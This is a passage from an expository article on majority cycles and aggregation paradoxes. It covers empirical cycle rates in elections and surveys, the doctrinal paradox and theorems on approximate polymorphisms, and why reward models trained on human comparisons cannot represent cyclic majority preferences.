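Agreement within small groups has a much weaker effect. In a second model, each voter interacts with one partner. As agreement between partners grows, the probability of a majority cycle among three alternatives falls from 8.8% to about 7.1%, then rises back to 8.8% because partners who always agree act like a single voter. There is no threshold, and the quantitative Arrow theorem holds however strong the agreement is. Koehler and Mossel suggest that stronger coordination within close-knit communities could likewise make cycles more common if the communities have few links to each other. They conjecture that the theorem holds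 on any network if interactions are weak enough relative to each voter's number of contacts, but they have proved it only for networks where each voter interacts with everyone else or with a single partner.

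## 1992 to 2025: how often cycles appear in elections and surveys

When voters are independent, majority cycles are common in a large electorate only if opinion is almost evenly split on every pair of alternatives or already contains a cycle. Ordinary ballots record only a first choice, so most election results can't be used to check whether real opinion is like this. Researchers have instead relied on elections with ranked ballots and on surveys in which people rate several parties or politicians.

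### Early counts and the 9.4% figure

Much of the early evidence came from universities and professional associations. In *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Cycle?* (1992), Scott Feld and Bernard Grofman analysed 36 elections. Regenwetter and three co-authors (2007) studied four American Psychological Association elections in which large numbers of members ranked five candidates. They found strong statistical evidence that the Condorcet, Borda and plurality results agreed. A follow-up in 2014 drew 3,000 random samples of ballots from each of 12 of the association's elections. According to Song's *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (2021), fewer than 0.3% of these samples contained a paradox.

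Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review of earlier studies found a much higher rate, with 25 paradoxes in 265 elections, or 9.4%. This is close to the 8.8% that impartial culture predicts for three alternatives, but it is weak evidence for that model or for how often cycles occur among all votes, because scholars have more reason to write about a vote that produced a cycle than about one that did not. According to Song, the review covered 47 studies published between 1955 and 2010, almost all of which dealt with only a few elections. Two Dutch studies from the 1990s, for example, each examined a single parliamentary decision and reported a likely cycle in it.

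Van Deemen concluded that the paradox's practical importance was still unsettled. Gehrlein's earlier survey of the literature, in *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006), found clear cases in actual elections but no sign that they were widespread.

### Ranked ballots in public elections

The spread of ranked-choice voting in the United States has made a less selective count possible. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) uses ballots from 182 elections for a single political office, mostly mayor or city councillor. Only one (0.5%) had no Condorcet winner.

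Even this figure is somewhat too high for American ranked-choice elections in general. Graham-Squire and McCune left out every election in which one candidate had a majority of first-place votes, because such a candidate beats every rival head to head and the problems they were studying cannot arise. They estimate that there were at least 100 of these elections, and including them would bring the rate below 0.4%.

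In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) assembled a larger collection of elections while testing a new voting method. Two of the 538 American elections, 28 of which were for offices in the American Psychological Association, had no Condorcet winner. Neither did 14 of the 1,070 Scottish council elections (1.3%). All 328 Australian elections had a Condorcet winner. The Scottish elections had more candidates than the American ones (seven on average, compared with five) and far fewer voters (about 5,100, compared with 71,000). Having more candidates makes it more likely that there is no Condorcet winner, and so does having fewer voters when opinion leans clearly one way.

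Some of the Scottish cases may not be cycles. Todd and Volić require a Condorcet winner to beat every rival, so an exact tie at the top also leaves an election without one. Maximin, a Condorcet method, ends in a tie in two of the 14 elections.

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections in 2024–25, including some 2,000 political elections from the same three countries. It rates instant-runoff voting and Condorcet methods as the best performers and finds that they elect the same candidate in the vast majority of cases. This agreement does not by itself show that cycles are rare, because the methods can agree even when there is a cycle. In both of the American elections without a Condorcet winner, three standard Condorcet methods elect the same candidate as instant-runoff.

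The institute also generated millions of artificial elections from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) uses the same survey and finds a Condorcet winner in more than 99% of its simulated elections.

### The Minneapolis cycle of 2021

The one exception among the 182 American elections was a race for the Ward 2 seat on the Minneapolis city council. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, believed it to be the first documented cycle in an American political election. Five candidates ran, and each of the leading three lost to one of the others. The ballot counts give these results:

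| Contest | Votes | Margin | Ballots with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yusra Arab beats Cam Gordon | 4,324 to 4,099 | 225 | 492 |
| Cam Gordon beats Robin Worlobah | 3,708 to 3,635 | 73 | 1,572 |
| Robin Worlobah beats Yusra Arab | 4,056 to 4,037 | 19 | 822 |

Instant-runoff voting elected Worlobah. Gordon had the fewest first-place votes of the three and was eliminated first, although more voters preferred Gordon to Worlobah than the reverse.

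The cycle depends on very small margins, as one would expect from the models. There were 8,915 ballots, whose square root is 94, and two of the three margins are smaller than that. (Todd and Volić put the smallest margin at 15 instead of 19, which does not change the outcome.)

The cycle also depends on how one reads incomplete ballots. Minneapolis allowed voters to rank only three candidates, and many ranked fewer. The 822 ballots in the last row support Gordon but do not rank Worlobah or Arab. If these voters had favoured Arab over Worlobah by just 20 votes, Arab would have beaten both rivals and there would have been no cycle. We therefore can't tell from the cyclic ballots whether the voters' full preferences were also cyclic.

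The second American cycle occurred in a 2022 election for the Oakland school board. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Officials first declared Resnick the winner, then found an error in the instant-runoff count and declared Hutchinson elected.

### Surveys of parties and politicians

Surveys let researchers study countries that do not use ranked ballots. Respondents also have no reason to misreport their preferences, since their answers do not elect anyone. However, a sample can contain a cycle when the population has none, or miss one that exists.

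Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, reported a cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. Researchers had not documented a cycle in any large electorate before then.

Song looked for cycles in 1,022 surveys from 1977 to 2019 in the Politbarometer, a German series that runs roughly once a month. Each survey covered four to 21 well-known politicians, whom respondents scored from −5 to 5, and the average survey had 930 respondents. For each pair of politicians, Song counted only respondents who had scored both. Of 181,579 triples of politicians, 206 (0.11%) formed a cycle, including semi-cycles, in which a tie replaces a majority.

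The widest study, by Barbaro and Kurella, found no robust cycle in 253 national elections. It uses surveys taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections between 1996 and 2021. The 424,413 respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treated equal ratings as indifference, and ranked unrated parties below rated ones.

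None of the 212 parliamentary surveys contained a cycle at the top. If the elections are independent, this is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%. The only survey without a Condorcet winner was about Peru's 2011 presidential election.

To test how much these results depended on who happened to answer, Barbaro and Kurella used the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. For each election, they drew 10,000 new samples of the same size from the original respondents, so that some people appeared several times and others not at all. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the samples contained a cycle. In the Peruvian presidential election, 26% of the samples did. But when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the Peruvian cycle disappeared from every sample,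 and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them.

The weights did not always remove cycles. In the 2007 Croatian election, they raised the share of samples with a cycle to 11.4%. Many of the elections had no weights available. The evidence that Peru had no real cycle is good, but a few of the other elections could have had one that the original sample missed.

Barbaro and Kurella also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including sets that could not affect the winner. They found five cycles in 8,099 triples, or 0.06%. Under impartial culture, one would expect about 710. Four of the five involved only parties or candidates that lost to a Condorcet winner, and the fifth was the Peruvian cycle.

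### Films, cities and internet polls

Cycles are just as rare in some nonpolitical data. Nicholas Mattei built elections from the star ratings that 480,189 Netflix users gave to films. He took three random sets of 2,000 films and examined every triple for which more than 350 people had rated all three films. According to Song's summary, between 0.04% and 0.06% of the triples formed a cycle.

Other collections give very different results. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, gathered 7,582 sets of rankings from sports, music charts and lists of cities, countries and universities. In a Tour de France "election", for instance, the riders are the candidates and each stage counts as a vote ranking them by finishing time. To compare sources of different sizes, they drew random elections with 15 candidates and 30 votes from each source.

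Overall, 86% of these elections had a Condorcet winner. Another 8% had only a weak one, which loses to nobody but ties with at least one rival. The share with a Condorcet winner was lowest, at 37%, in the elections that ranked cities by 12 measures of quality of life. Another 28% of those had only a weak one, and in the remaining third or so, every city lost to some other city.

Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. Of these, 26.4% had no Condorcet winner. Ties are likely to account for some of these cases, because the polls tend to be small. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots.

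### Why the rates differ so much

These counts measure different events in very different groups of voters:

| Ballots | Event | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| National election surveys, 59 countries | A given triple cycles | 0.06% |
| German surveys of politicians | A given triple cycles | 0.11% |
| National election surveys, 59 countries | No Condorcet winner | 0.4% |
| US ranked-choice elections | No Condorcet winner | 0.4% |
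| Scottish council elections | No Condorcet winner | 1.3% |
| National election surveys, 59 countries | A cycle exists somewhere | 2.0% |
| Elections in studies up to 2010 | Reported paradox | 9.4% |
| Sports, charts and indicators | No Condorcet winner | 14% |
| Small internet polls | No Condorcet winner | 26% |

Three of the rows come from the same survey data. Barbaro and Kurella found five cyclic triples, which is 0.06% of all triples. Each was in a different election, so 2.0% of elections contained a cycle, but only one of those elections lacked a Condorcet winner. Counting elections with a cycle instead of cyclic triples therefore raises the rate by a factor of more than 30. The difference could be larger in Song's data, where an average survey contains 178 triples. If all 206 cycles occurred in different surveys, a fifth of the surveys would contain one.

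A missing Condorcet winner does not always mean a cycle, either. Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no strict Condorcet winner, but all had at least one weak Condorcet winner, a party that no other party beat in a pairwise majority comparison. Their results therefore need not contradict Barbaro and Kurella's.

Indifference could hide cycles, since allowing it made them less common in simulations. An 11-point scale produces many equal ratings, so Barbaro and Kurella ran a second test that broke all the ties. They added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating and did this 10,000 times for each election, which also sometimes reversed ratings one or two points apart. Only four elections had cycles in more than 5% of the runs. Breaking the ties made cycles less frequent in the 2003 Icelandic election, from 11% of the bootstrap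 samples to 2% of the runs. Indifference is therefore not the main reason for the low rate of cycles in these surveys.

Incomplete answers matter most when a contest is very close. Graham-Squire and McCune treat the candidates a voter leaves off the ballot as tied for last place. In 72 of their 182 elections, the rules prevented voters from ranking every candidate, so a blank could mean indifference or a lack of space. Barbaro and Kurella tested their treatment of missing ratings by replacing each one with the party's median rating. This sometimes changed the Condorcet winner but did not make cycles noticeably more common.

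The contrast between political and non-political choices is harder to interpret, because the non-political data also tend to have fewer voters and more alternatives. Cycles are about as rare in the Netflix triples, which each have hundreds of voters, as they are among parties. The city rankings have only 12 original "voters", which measure different things, such as separate aspects of living standards, so there is little reason to expect them to agree.

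### Do voters share a left–right ordering?

The usual explanation for the scarcity of cycles in politics is that voters see the parties in roughly the same order from left to right. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that cycles cannot occur if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the parties can be arranged on a line so that each voter likes parties less the further they are from that voter's favourite in either direction. Voters can still disagree completely about which party is best, but for any three parties, no voter ranks the middle one last.

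With a left, a centre and a right party, a cycle requires at least one voter to rank the centre party last, which single-peaked preferences do not allow. In one possible cycle, a majority prefers left to centre and another majority prefers right to left. Two majorities of the same electorate must overlap, so at least one voter ranks right first, left second and centre last. By the same argument, a cycle in the other direction requires a voter who ranks left first, right second and centre last.

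Real electorates contain some voters with nearly every ranking, so the condition never holds exactly, but the overlap argument still limits cycles when the exceptions are few. If nobody is indifferent and the two majorities are 53% each, at least 6% of voters must rank the parties right, left, centre. If only 5% do, a cycle with majorities that large is impossible, although one with smaller majorities could still occur.

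In survey data from the 2017 Dutch election, for example, respondents placed the liberal party D66 between the conservative VVD and the left-wing GroenLinks. D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD led GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle as long as D66 kept its narrow lead over GroenLinks. But of the 368 respondents who preferred GroenLinks to the VVD, only 50 also preferred the VVD to D66. So if GroenLinks overtakes the VVD in a new sample, the VVD is less likely to overtake D66 in that sample.

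Barbaro and Kurella illustrate this with 16 hypothetical extra respondents, who would all need to hold that one rare ranking. The example makes a cycle look less likely than it is, because each bootstrap sample redraws all 938 respondents. But they are right that two narrow margins do not make a cycle likely if reversing one makes the other harder to reverse.

Barbaro and Kurella also tested whether ideology predicts the ratings across 249 elections. Respondents had placed themselves and the parties on a left–right scale, and the two researchers adjusted these answers for differences in how people use such scales. People gave much lower ratings to parties further from their own position. The full statistical model accounts for 83% of the variation in ratings, but it includes allowances for individual respondents and for differences between elections. Average ideological distance accounts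 for 51%. The result also depends on the adjustment. A simpler version in their working paper, which used the original 11-point positions, had a fit of only 27%.

Other results in the same study count against a single left–right ordering. Barbaro and Kurella estimated that describing the ratings required three dimensions in 49% of elections and two in another 34%, so one dimension was enough in at most 17%. Black's result does not apply with two or more dimensions, and a position that beats every other possible position then exists only under very special conditions.

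Cycles can still be rare in several dimensions if opinion has a clear centre. In a model that Jack Good and Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1976, voters' ideal positions form a bell-shaped cloud, and each voter prefers nearer candidates. In a large electorate, a candidate closer to the centre of the cloud beats one further away, so majorities rank the candidates by distance from the centre and cannot form a cycle. Tideman and Florenz Plassmann later found that such models fitted real ballots and survey data better than impartial culture did. Their simulations with 1,000 voters produced cycles 0.53% of the time, and the rate approached zero as the electorate grew.

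Another possibility is that some politicians are more popular than others across the electorate. Song compared the median scores of 55,321 pairs of politicians. The medians differed in 41,512 pairs, and the politician with the lower median won the head-to-head comparison in only 213 of these, or 0.5%. This never happened when the medians were more than one point apart. Medians are numbers, so majorities that follow them cannot form a cycle. Song used the gaps between refined medians to estimate the chance of each majority result, and obtained a cycle rate far below the predictions of impartial culture. This does not rule out ideology, since a centrist politician may have a high median because few voters strongly dislike the centre.

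In Boehmer and Schaar's rankings, very few elections were single-peaked or close to it, yet 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, so a shared ordering is not necessary for one. The share was about 96% or higher in the sources where the votes were most alike, such as weekly tennis rankings. In those sources, general agreement about which candidates are best is enough to prevent most cycles.

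Barbaro and Kurella acknowledged in their working paper that they could not explain why cycles were so rare, because their data contained almost no cycles to compare with the other cases. The published article adds evidence that preferences are far from random but does not solve this problem. Testing the left–right explanation would require knowing whether cycles become more common as the shared ordering weakens.

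The Minneapolis ballots fit that prediction. Among those that ranked at least two of the three leading candidates, 41% put Arab last, 31% put Gordon last and 28% put Worlobah last. Whichever candidate one places in the middle, at least 28% of these voters violate the ordering by ranking that candidate last, compared with a third under impartial culture. But one election, with a cycle that 20 votes could have removed, is very little evidence for a general explanation.

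## 2010 to 2026: the same result for classifications and yes-or-no judgements

In a majority cycle, the group gives the same answer to three questions (a over b? b over c? c over a?), though no single voter's ranking allows this. Other questions can have the same problem. Suppose each member of a group answers a list of questions, some combinations of answers are inconsistent, and nobody gives an inconsistent list. If the group settles each question separately, how often will its own list be inconsistent? Judgement aggregation is the study of such problems, and voting on rankings is one case of it.

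### The doctrinal paradox

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| Judge | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly, but the three majority decisions contradict the law. The defendant loses if the court votes on the two premises and derives the verdict, but wins if it votes on the verdict directly. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes their admission that they had "no clear understanding" of how a court should proceed. *The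 Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions of the paradox to Guilbaud in 1952 and Vacca in 1922.

Four lists of answers are consistent. If each judge is equally likely to hold any of them, independently of the other judges, six of the 64 possible profiles for three judges produce the paradox, or 9.4%. In a large group the rate approaches 25%, because each premise wins a majority half the time, independently of the other, but the conclusion almost never does, since only about a quarter of the group accepts both premises.

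### Rules that are always consistent

An item-by-item rule that always turns consistent lists into a consistent list is called a polymorphism, a term from algebra. An approximate polymorphism does this for all but a small fraction of profiles. Arrow's theorem lists the exact polymorphisms for rankings, and its quantitative version shows that every approximate polymorphism is close to an exact one.

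The exact polymorphisms for the doctrinal paradox include oligarchies as well as dictatorships. In an oligarchy, a fixed set of judges decides, and the court answers yes to a question only if all of them do. This rule is always consistent, because everyone in the set accepts both premises exactly when everyone in the set accepts the conclusion. The only other possibility is a court that always rejects liability and one of the premises. Oligarchies are not very useful in large groups, however. If ten people each have a veto, a premise passes in only one of the 1,024 possible combinations of their votes.

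### From a bound that depends on n to one that does not

Nehama (2010), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, showed that any item-by-item rule that rarely produces the doctrinal paradox is close to one that never does. The proof starts from a judge who rejects the first premise. This judge must also reject the conclusion, whatever they think of the second premise. Suppose the court accepts the first premise anyway, and this judge's vote decides the second. Switching that vote changes the court's answer on the second premise but not on the conclusion, so one of the two profiles is inconsistent. The probability of the paradox is therefore at least

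¼ × (chance that the first premise passes when judge i rejects it) × (influence of judge i on the second premise).

For a three-judge majority, the bound is ¼ × ¼ × ½, or 3.1%, compared with a true rate of 9.4%. With 1,001 judges, the bound is 0.3%, although the true rate is almost exactly 25%.

If the paradox is rare, this product must be small for every judge. Each judge then has either a near-veto over the first premise or little influence on the second. The judges with near-vetoes form the oligarchy, and the proof replaces the court's rule with one that ignores everybody else. The small errors from ignoring the other judges add up, so the bound depends on the number of voters n. A rule at distance d from every item-by-item rule that is always consistent must produce the paradox with probability at least (d/10)⁵/n². With 1,000 voters and a distance of 10%, this lower bound is 10⁻¹⁶.

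Nehama also covered rules that are only approximately item-by-item. Such a rule agrees with an exactly item-by-item rule at most profiles. The exact rule can therefore be inconsistent only slightly more often than the approximate one, and the theorem applies to the exact rule. Nehama notes that the same step extends Keller's theorem on rankings to rules that sometimes cycle and sometimes violate IIA.

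In *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019), Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues removed the dependence on n. Suppose the votes on the first premise are known and those on the second are still random. If the first premise has passed, the conclusion must pass exactly when the second does, which happens with a fixed probability λ; if the first has failed, the conclusion must fail. So for nearly every set of votes on the first premise, the conclusion's chance of passing must be close to λ or zero.

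But this chance is an average over the random votes on the second premise, and averaging smooths out the effect of most individual votes. Such an average can be limited to two values only if it depends almost entirely on a few people. Once the number of people who matter is bounded, any rule that can be inconsistent has at least some minimum probability of being so, and a rule that is inconsistent less often than that is never inconsistent.

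### Other conclusions, and a rule that beats majority

The conclusion can also be a function of the premises other than "a and b". For example, a hiring committee might accept a candidate who meets at least two of three criteria. *Approximate Polymorphisms* (Chase, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) covers every conclusion that is a function of the premises, assuming that the answers to the premises are uniformly random. The group can combine its members' answers with the same function f for every question or with a different function for each. If the hiring committee uses a single f and is rarely inconsistent, f must be close to a constant, to one member's answers or to the reverse of that member's answers.

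When the conclusion is that exactly one of two premises is true, the consistent rules are parities, which depend on whether the number of yes votes in a fixed set of people is odd or even. Computer scientists had settled this case in 1990 while looking for a quick way to test programs.

There is an exception when the conclusion is "not both a and b" or "neither a nor b". With "not both", about half the group says yes to each premise, but about three quarters say yes to the conclusion. A single function can therefore treat premises and conclusions differently based only on the number of yes votes. Let f require a yes from both person 1 and person 2 when at most 60% of the group says yes, and a yes from either of them otherwise. The group then accepts a premise if both people do and accepts "not both" if at least one of them does, and these results are consistent. With 1,001 people, f gives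 an inconsistent result in fewer than one profile in a billion, because a vote total almost never falls on the wrong side of 60%. f is close to a consistent rule that uses different functions for the premises and the conclusion, but it is not close to any single function that is always consistent.

The same trick can do better than majority voting on "a and b". With 1,001 people, a group could accept a premise if a majority does, and accept the conclusion if at least 263 people do. This reduces the rate of inconsistency from 25% to about 18.5%. Chase and colleagues proved that this is the minimum for large groups if f gives yes about half the time and its result is almost uncorrelated with the parity of any small set of votes. Filmus and colleagues had conjectured a minimum of 25%. The 18.5% minimum is the counterpart of the 8.8% minimum for rankings, but here majority voting does not attain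 it.

### Every rule of consistency for yes-or-no answers

Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, extended the result to every rule of consistency for a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. People answer independently, with any common distribution that gives each consistent list of answers a positive probability, and the group may use a different function for each question. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, independent of the number of people, such that if the group's list is inconsistent with probability at most δ, each of its functions is within ε of the corresponding function in a rule that is always consistent. Mossel's theorem is the special case for rankings.

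Whether this theorem implies an impossibility depends on which exact polymorphisms exist, because some consistency rules are easy to satisfy. Suppose a committee can fund at most one of several projects and each member approves at most one. Two projects cannot both get a majority, since some member would have had to approve both, so majority voting is always consistent in this case.

The proof first finds a limited number of people such that, once their answers are fixed, nobody else usually has much influence on any question. It then uses the "It Ain't Over Till It's Over" theorem. Under this theorem, if no voter has much influence and the result is uncertain, it usually remains uncertain even after most of the votes, chosen at random, have been counted. Alekseev and Filmus reveal votes so that the remaining uncertainties are independent across questions. Every combination of answers that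 are each still reasonably likely must then occur with some minimum probability. If one of these combinations were inconsistent, the group would be inconsistent too often. Removing the unlikely answers therefore leaves a rule that is always consistent and close to the original.

### Sorting objects into categories

Some questions have more than two answers. Suppose three managers assign four tasks to teams A, B and C, and every team must get at least one task.

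| Manager | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B | B |
| 2 | A | C | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | C | B |
| Majority | A | A | B | B |

Each manager gives team C something to do, but the majority leaves it idle. The economists François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin had shown that, with three or more categories, only a dictatorship avoids this at every profile if the group decides each object separately and respects unanimity. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, proved a quantitative version under these conditions:

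- There are at least two categories and at least as many objects as categories, but not exactly two of each.
- People sort the objects independently, using the same distribution. It gives a positive probability to every sorting that leaves no category empty, and it treats all categories alike.
- The group's decision on each object is not nearly constant. For a small ε, no category receives the object in 1 − ε or more of all vote combinations.

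If the group's result then leaves a category empty with probability at most δ, the group nearly copies one person, up to the same relabelling of the categories for every object. For each object, the group's choice matches that person's relabelled choice in at least 1 − ε of vote combinations. As before, δ is positive and does not depend on the number of people.

The two-by-two case is different because neither category can be empty, so the two objects must go to different categories. Each person therefore makes a single yes-or-no choice, and with an odd number of people, majority voting on each object always separates the two objects.

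Without the third condition, a group could always send task 1 to team A, task 2 to team B and task 3 to team C, and decide task 4 in any way it liked. Requiring unanimity instead would not be enough, because the group could follow unanimous votes and otherwise use a fixed assignment that keeps every team busy. With many people, unanimous votes are so rare that this rule would almost never leave a team idle, even though nobody would be close to being a dictator.

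To list the rules that never leave a category empty, Filmus mostly needed to check groups of one person. With three or more categories, if there were a rule outside the list for a larger group, there would also be one for a single person. ChatGPT helped prove the one-person case.

A ranking is also a classification, with one alternative in each position. The item-by-item condition then differs from Arrow's, because the group's position for an alternative depends only on the positions that voters give it. Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach*, had already relaxed this condition instead of the requirement that the group always produce a valid ranking. They measured how often an alternative's position changes when one voter rearranges only the other alternatives. If these probabilities add up to at most ε over all voters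 and alternatives, the rule is within a constant times k⁸ε of a fixed ranking or of one voter's ranking with the positions relabelled. They proved similar results for groups that choose only a winner, or a president and two vice-presidents.

Filmus also covered sorting objects into unlabelled groups, where people decide for each pair of objects whether the two belong together. Majority voting can put a with b and b with c but separate a from c. If a rule rarely produces such contradictions and no pair is nearly always apart, the rule is close to an oligarchy, which joins two objects only if all its members do.

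### Open cases and the size of the minimums

For questions with three or more answers, the general theorem of Alekseev and Filmus applies only if, for each question, there is a consistent list of answers that stays consistent whatever the answer to that question is. Sorting four tasks among three teams, with at least one task per team, meets this condition because the spare task can go to any team. Sorting three tasks among three teams does not, so Filmus needed a separate proof for equal numbers of tasks and teams. The simplest case that the general method cannot handle has three questions with answers 0, 1 or 2, whose sum must not be divisible by three. The theory is also incomplete when the group's list has to satisfy a different rule from the individual lists, for example when people submit full rankings but the group may leave some pairs undecided.

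The general theorems prove that the error rate has a positive minimum, but the minimum is far too small to be useful in practice. In the theorem for all yes-or-no questions, δ is of "tower type", roughly one divided by a tower of powers such as 2^(2^(2^…)) that gets taller as ε shrinks. A tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits. Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that δ could instead be a fixed power of ε, or even proportional to it. Parity rules already have a bound proportional to ε, and sorting equal numbers of objects and categories has one proportional to ε⁴, with an unspecified constant.

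How often the doctrinal paradox occurs depends heavily on people's opinions. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice, and that its likelihood has received much less attention than the likelihood of voting paradoxes. Unlike majority cycles, it does not require near-ties or a cyclic pattern of opinion. If each of 101 people accepts each of two premises independently with probability 60%, both premises usually pass, but only about 36% of the group accepts both. Majority voting then produces the paradox about 96% of the time. In very large groups, the paradox is almost certain whenever the probability of accepting each premise is between 50% and 71%. But it never occurs if the people who accept one premise are the same ones who accept the other.

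## 2023 to 2026: cycles in human feedback used to train AI models

Companies that build AI chatbots ask many people to compare several responses to a prompt, then train one model on all the answers. Aggregating these answers resembles an election in which the raters are the voters and the responses are the alternatives, so n is the number of raters and k is the number of responses to a prompt. If the raters disagree, the majority preferences can form a Condorcet cycle.

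### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each response y a single score r(y). The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(a rater prefers y to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a response that leads by 1.1 points has a 75% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

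The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximises the average score minus τ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and have scores of 1.1, 0.7 and 0. If τ is 1, the fully trained model gives them with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%. If τ is 0.1, it gives the first one 98% of the time. With a penalty this weak, the model's output depends mostly on which response has the highest score.

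### Scores that contradict majorities

A reward model gives each response a numerical score, so its ranking can't contain a cycle, even if it learns from raters whose majorities form one. In that case, it fails by ranking the responses in an order that contradicts at least one majority.

The Borda count avoids cycles in the same way. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses as the Borda count does, if the reward model can give any response any score. To see why, suppose raters compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by actual average win rate, which gives the Borda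 order.

Like the Borda count, training can therefore score one response above another that most raters prefer, even when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five raters rank three responses in the order a, b, c, and the other three rank them c, a, b. Response c beats each of the others by three to two, but a wins seven of its ten comparisons and c wins only six, so training gives a the highest score. The fitted formula predicts that 58% of raters prefer a to c, but only 40% do.

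If the developers drop b from the data, c gets the higher score. Reward-model training therefore violates IIA, as the Borda count does, so the quantitative Arrow theorem doesn't apply to it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated a population with the same split. RLHF gave a probability close to 1 to the response with the best average, although another response won a majority against each of the others.

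*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the scores also depend on which pairs the raters compare. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer response a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, which forms a cycle. If the data cover all three pairs equally, all three responses get the same score. If nobody compares c with a, the cycle doesn't show up in the data, and a gets the highest score and c the lowest, even though two thirds of raters would choose c over a.

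### When some reward model matches every majority

Bradley–Terry is only one way of linking scores to choices. In their *Annals of Statistics* paper, Liu and colleagues ask whether any scores could match the majorities. To match, y must score higher than y′, by any amount, whenever a majority prefers y. They prove that, if no pair ties, such scores exist exactly when the majorities contain no cycle.

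Scores can't match preferences that contain a cycle, because scores can't form one. If the preferences contain no cycle, matching scores always exist. To find them, we start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it. Without a cycle, this walk never returns to an earlier response, so it must end at one that beats all the others. We give that response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

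Liu and colleagues then show that with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle tends to 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses, k, grows. The proof uses the fact that under impartial culture, triples that share no responses are independent. With three raters, the probability of no cycle is at most about (17/18)^(k/3), which falls below one half at 39 responses.

Their second version uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight, so some responses can be better than others. A rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. Equal weights give impartial culture. If all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of a cycle still tends to 1 exponentially, but the speed now depends on those bounds and on the number of raters.

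Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based methods such as RLHF cannot fully align a model with human preferences. This conclusion needs a large qualification, at least for the Luce model.

### Small panels and long lists

In the Luce model, a rater prefers y to y′ with a probability equal to y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A reward model can therefore represent the population's preferences perfectly, and any cycle comes from asking only a few people.

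Suppose a, b and c have weights 3, 2 and 1. In the population, 60% prefer a to b, 67% prefer b to c and 75% prefer a to c. The rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b have probabilities 1/3, 1/12 and 1/10. Three raters can hold one each in six ways, so this cycle has a probability of 6 × 1/360, or 1/60. The opposite cycle has the same probability, so a panel of three cycles one time in 30. More raters eventually remove the problem, which doesn't happen under impartial culture:

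| Raters (n) | Weights 3, 2 and 1 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 6.9% |
| 101 | Less than 1 in a million | 8.7% |

The theorem instead holds the number of raters fixed and adds responses. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe it as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but adding annotators makes cycles less likely when the list of responses is fixed and their weights are unequal. Adding responses produces cycles because all the weights must lie between the same two bounds, so more and more responses have nearly equal weights, and a small panel is bound to get some of the close comparisons wrong.

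Whether such a cycle is a failure depends on whom the raters represent. If they are a sample of future users, a transitive set of scores may be closer to what users want than the panel's majorities are. The cycle reflects the group's actual majority preferences if the raters are everyone whose preferences count.

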